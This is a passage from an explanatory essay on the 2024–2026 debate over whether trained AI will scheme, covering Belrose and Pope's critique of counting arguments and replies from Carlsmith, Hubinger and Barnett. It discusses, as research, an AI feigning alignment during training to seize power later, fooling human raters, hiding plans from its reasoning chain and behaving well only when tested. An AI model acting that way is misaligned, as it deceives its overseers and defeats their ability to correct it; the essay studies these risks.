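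The gap matters more because of how quickly she expected AI to improve. She called the idea of an extreme, sudden takeoff "pretty ludicrous", but she agreed with a forecast from a report that another commenter had linked to. It said that AI would go from matching human professionals at almost all cognitive tasks to surpassing them very significantly in less than a year. She accepted this provided that "significantly" meant something like five times better. Her argument relies on developers testing each generation thoroughly before they use it to build the next. If several generations arrive within that year, developers will have only a few months to test each one, and AIs will do most of the checking, though people will have had little time to test the alignment of those AIs.

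## 2024 to 2026: the argument about scheming, and new concerns

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope turned to scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they disputed an argument from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith.

According to this argument, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until it is free to act. More possible goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer unless something else favours honesty. Belrose had already rejected this reasoning in the pause debate, where she complained that Hubinger's version assumed training picks an AI's goals "uniformly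 at random".

### The same count applied to ordinary learning

Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. To do well on new data, a network has to learn a fairly specific function (a rule that gives an output for every input). A network that has only memorised its training data can give any outputs on other data. Far more functions fail on new data than succeed, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that fits its training data but fails on new data, which is called overfitting. Before deep learning took off, researchers commonly expected overfitting in any model with more adjustable numbers than data points.

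For example, suppose a network has to learn the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and its training data give all but four of them. The remaining four questions can be answered in 2^4 = 16 ways, so 16 functions fit the data perfectly, but only one answers every question correctly. A function chosen uniformly at random from those 16 would be the correct one 1 time in 16. With 20 missing answers, the chance would be about one in a million.

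But training is not equally likely to produce every function. Even with 15 wrong functions and only one right one, training would succeed 90% of the time (135/150) if it made the right function 135 times as likely as each wrong one.

Belrose and Pope used an example from Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network was trained on only 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has about 430 million digits. A function picked uniformly at random from these would get about one in 19,999 unseen problems right, but trained networks do learn to add pairs they were not trained on.

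Networks that fail on new data aren't hard to find if you look for them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, although many of the bad networks had similar weights.

Both counting arguments depend on the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every outcome the same probability if you have no reason to favour any. It works for the faces of a die because people make dice so that each face is equally likely. In other cases, the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you gave every angle of a die the same probability, you would expect it to come to rest on a corner as often as on a face, but it almost never does. If you count only two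 possibilities, that something happens or that it doesn't, everything has a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope concluded that the number of possible schemers is no evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

### Replies from Carlsmith and Hubinger

Carlsmith welcomed the essay, and wrote that it would be "super good news" if all the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus. But he preferred a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argued that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer, and nobody knows quite what training favours, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He had admitted in his report that this version was "not especially principled".

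Carlsmith defended it with an example in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about his tastes, you should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. If he chose a restaurant uniformly at random, the probability would be 91%. Now you learn that Bob also went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led you to expect the cinema, but that is hardly a reason to be confident that he avoided Chinese food. In the same way, Carlsmith thought, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence about what training favours, but not necessarily about which goals it favours.

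To conclude from good generalisation that AI will be honest, Belrose and Pope would have to identify a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith considered whether that property could be behaving similarly on old and new data, but a schemer pursues the same goal on both, so it would have this property too.

The parody's biggest weakness is that success on new data is strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming. Testing a network that overfits will reveal the problem, because it gets some of the four open answers wrong, whereas a capable schemer gets all four right in order to look trustworthy.

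Hubinger thought the essay contained "a subtle but basic mathematical mistake". He wanted to count the programs a network might implement, not the functions, because a great many programs can carry out a simple function. As an invented example, suppose a program has 20 bits. A simple rule that is right everywhere takes up 5 bits. The other 15 do nothing and can have any values, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs carry out the rule. Memorising the training answers takes up 15 bits and leaves 5 to determine what happens on new questions, so only 2^5 = 32 programs memorise the answers. Programs that carry out the simple rule outnumber those that memorise by 1,024 to 1, so the count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

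If Hubinger is right, the parody does not refute his version of the argument. Belrose doubted that such counts apply to neural networks at all. In an earlier comment, shown on her forum profile, *Nora Belrose*, she wrote that networks are biased towards "simple" functions but that she would be "shocked" if this had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. She thought a function was simple for a network, roughly, if small changes in the input made only small changes in the output.

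Another commenter, writing after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, defended Hubinger's approach. The commenter argued that an AI could have far more goals than the one its developers want, and that each of them is compatible with good behaviour in training if the AI is capable of scheming. But the commenter conceded to the optimists that deception takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. The commenter also conceded that counting goals provides negligible evidence of doom if AIs are unable to scheme for some other reason.

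Hubinger's correction shows that not every counting argument predicts overfitting. It doesn't show that schemers outnumber honest AIs among a large network's possible weights, because nobody has measured what share of those weights would produce a schemer. Both sides are guessing, and Belrose and Pope were right that a guess needs more support than a long list of possible goals.

### Whether an AI has goals to count

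Belrose and Pope also argued that even someone who accepts a limited principle of indifference should not apply it to an AI's goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer applies the principle only to the most fundamental factors that explain an outcome. Under that restriction, the counting argument might still work if an AI had a goal stored in one place that drove its behaviour. Belrose and Pope rejected the view that AIs have such goals, which they called goal realism. They thought an AI learns a collection of habits suited to different situations, and that a "goal" is a label people use to summarise the resulting behaviour.

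They imagined a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched through more and more plans, they expected it to find ones that exploit mistakes in the second program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Such a plan would be useless and bad for the patient. But they did not expect the system to plot against the hospital, for example by blackmailing it into cancelling surgery, even though its goal could be described as avoiding lawsuits.

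Carlsmith was not persuaded. He pointed out that people buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and they have that aim in mind at the time. He argued that if AIs plan in the same way, their goals are real enough for the argument. Matthew Barnett, whose essay Belrose had cited against a pause, added that developers will deliberately build AIs with goals in the ordinary sense, and that some of these goals will not be the ones the developers intended. Belrose replied that she and Pope agreed that "goals" would describe some AIs' behavior well. She said the attack on goal realism was a fallback that mattered only to people who still accepted some form of indifference.

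Her answer makes the philosophical question less important than it seems, because an AI that behaves well whenever someone can stop it, and seizes power when nobody can, is dangerous whether its goal is a thing inside it or a summary of its behaviour. Belrose and Pope wrote that training only has to produce systems that behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". But developers can't safely train an AI on a real opportunity to take over, so its behaviour in that situation depends on how well the good behaviour it learned in training carries over.

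### Whether good generalisation had to be engineered

In the essay, Belrose and Pope cited the success of deep learning as evidence that habits do carry over. They wrote that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want, since otherwise "it wouldn't be economically useful". In October 2024 a commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, objected that this bias had taken researchers years of work on regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage overfitting. Dukakis thought researchers could probably learn to prevent scheming with similar effort, but that the first networks large enough to scheme might do so by default, just as early networks had probably overfitted.

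Belrose doesn't seem to have replied. She and Pope had cited research in which wider networks usually generalised better than narrow ones and never worse, which suggests that overfitting does not simply get worse as networks grow. But in a footnote they limited this finding to cases where researchers had scaled the starting weights and learning rate to suit the network's width. Such scaling is also engineering, so the finding answers only part of the objection.

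Another commenter raised a more encouraging example from Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when they moved it. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. The AI then learned the rule they wanted, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new training data.

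So a small amount of engineering can make a large difference. But the researchers knew what to fix because they could watch the AI run past the coin. To train scheming away, developers have to find a failure that the AI is trying to hide, and if it can tell when they are testing it, passing the test is only weak evidence that it isn't scheming. Overfitting has always been much easier to detect, which is a good reason to doubt that researchers would solve scheming by the same kind of trial and error.

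### From a weak argument to a probability of 0.1%

Belrose and Pope concluded that people should put the chance of "the spontaneous emergence of scheming in future AI systems" at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Barnett agreed that the strict counting argument was very weak and the hazy one only slightly better, but he rejected this figure because he thought it was too early to be so confident about the inner workings of future AI. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, was more cautious than Belrose and Pope. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that his case "doesn't prove that scheming is impossible" but removes a common reason for expecting it.

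Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of scheming at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and that the counting argument had tripled their odds. If they abandon the argument, their odds fall to 1 to 9, or 10%. To get down to 0.1%, they still need evidence that is 111 times as likely in a world where AIs don't scheme as in one where they do.

Belrose and Pope offered some evidence of that kind, but only "very briefly", leaving the details for a later essay. They argued that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argued that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. Carlsmith thought this research was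 much more interesting than the dispute about indifference, and urged them to develop it.

The point about shallow networks has weakened since then. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they can work through many more steps than a single pass through the network allows. Developers can read that chain, but it helps them catch scheming only if the AI writes its plans there.

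Carlsmith named two arguments for scheming that the essay did not cover, both of which depend on the order in which a model learns things. In one, the model picks up a slightly wrong goal early, then becomes clever enough to realise it can protect that goal by playing along with training. In the other, training keeps adjusting a model with a slightly wrong goal until it scores as well as possible, and the smallest adjustment that achieves this turns it into a schemer. Carlsmith thought both arguments rely partly on the variety of possible goals, but are not just the counting argument restated.

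Barnett's own, simpler explanation was that the training data or the way developers score answers might reward AIs that scheme. Belrose replied that she saw no need to address this without "a concrete proposal about what that might look like." Yet Marks had described a similar problem three months earlier, when he worried that people would give high ratings to answers with errors subtle enough to fool them. An AI that learns to fool its raters is learning one of the skills it would need to seize power, even if it is not yet planning to do so.

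It is unclear whether scheming that grew out of such mistakes would count as "spontaneous", a term Barnett complained was vague. If the term covers only scheming that appears when developers have not rewarded anything like it, 0.1% is a much less surprising estimate, but the estimate then leaves out a route to scheming that many people consider more likely.

The figure is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the 1% risk of AI takeover that Belrose and Pope had estimated in November. If the probability of spontaneous scheming is at most 0.1%, it can account for at most a tenth of that 1%. The rest would have to come from other failures, such as scheming that developers accidentally reward or AIs that cause a disaster without hiding their aims. Belrose and Pope may have meant both figures as rough ways of saying "very unlikely".

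Barnett was fairly optimistic too, but for different reasons. He expected AIs to scheme about as often as people do, and pointed out that politicians routinely pretend to have more popular values than they do. This harms society, but society survives. He thought an AI that wanted something different from its owners would usually find it safer to bargain than to try to conquer the world, and that if experiments showed that scheming was a serious problem, companies and governments would spend more on preventing it. Belrose, by contrast, expected AIs to be "much more aligned than humans", because people would have far more control over them.

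### Interviews, work and meaning

Belrose has given several long interviews since the start of 2024. Wright spoke to her in January, a few weeks before the counting essay appeared. The interview's chapter titles include "Why Nora supports open-source AI" and "Inside the minds of the AI doomers". She had already taken a position on both subjects in 2023.

Machine Learning Street Talk released an interview with Belrose on 17 November 2024. According to the programme's description, she challenged the idea that powerful AI will pursue dangerous goals of its own, and again criticised counting arguments. The description also mentions her growing interest in Buddhism, which she thought might help people find meaning once AI does most practical work. She reportedly was not alarmed by that future.

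The description is a rough guide to the topics but not a reliable record of her views. According to it, she argues that the principle of indifference "may be insufficient" for dealing with existential risk, which is much milder than her published view that the principle is invalid. It also says the conversation explored how complex AI systems might behave unpredictably and dangerously, which could be a new worry of hers or a loose summary of what she and the host discussed.

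Her other interview with Wright was probably recorded in February 2025. Wright (2024), in *Interpreting AI's Acceleration*, gives the date as 18 February 2024, but much of the conversation seems to be about reasoning models and the sudden progress they brought, and OpenAI didn't release its first such model until September 2024. Two chapters are titled "Nora: AI may take my job within two years" and "Two roads to AI authoritarianism". These are Wright's headings, and they may leave out Belrose's qualifications or present as a forecast something she only called possible.

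Even if the headings are accurate, they don't show that she had raised her estimate of takeover risk. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still take someone's job. The question of how people will find meaning when AI does most of the work arises mainly if humanity keeps control of AI, so an interest in it fits her earlier optimism.

Belrose counts permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so if she came to think it more likely, her total for all existential risks would rise even if her figure for AI takeover stayed at 1%. But she and Pope had both written in 2023 about the danger of tyranny, and a 2025 conversation about authoritarianism may have covered the same points.

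If she believed that AI would soon do her research job, that would matter more for the 1% estimate itself, because faster progress leaves developers less time to test each generation of AI. But in 2023 she already expected rapid progress, so a short timeline would not necessarily have changed her mind.

Belrose does not seem to have revised or reaffirmed her 1% estimate in 2025 or 2026, so her current estimate is unknown. Her latest published probability appears to be the 0.1% from February 2024, which covers only spontaneous scheming. She does not seem to have withdrawn her optimism or her opposition to a pause.
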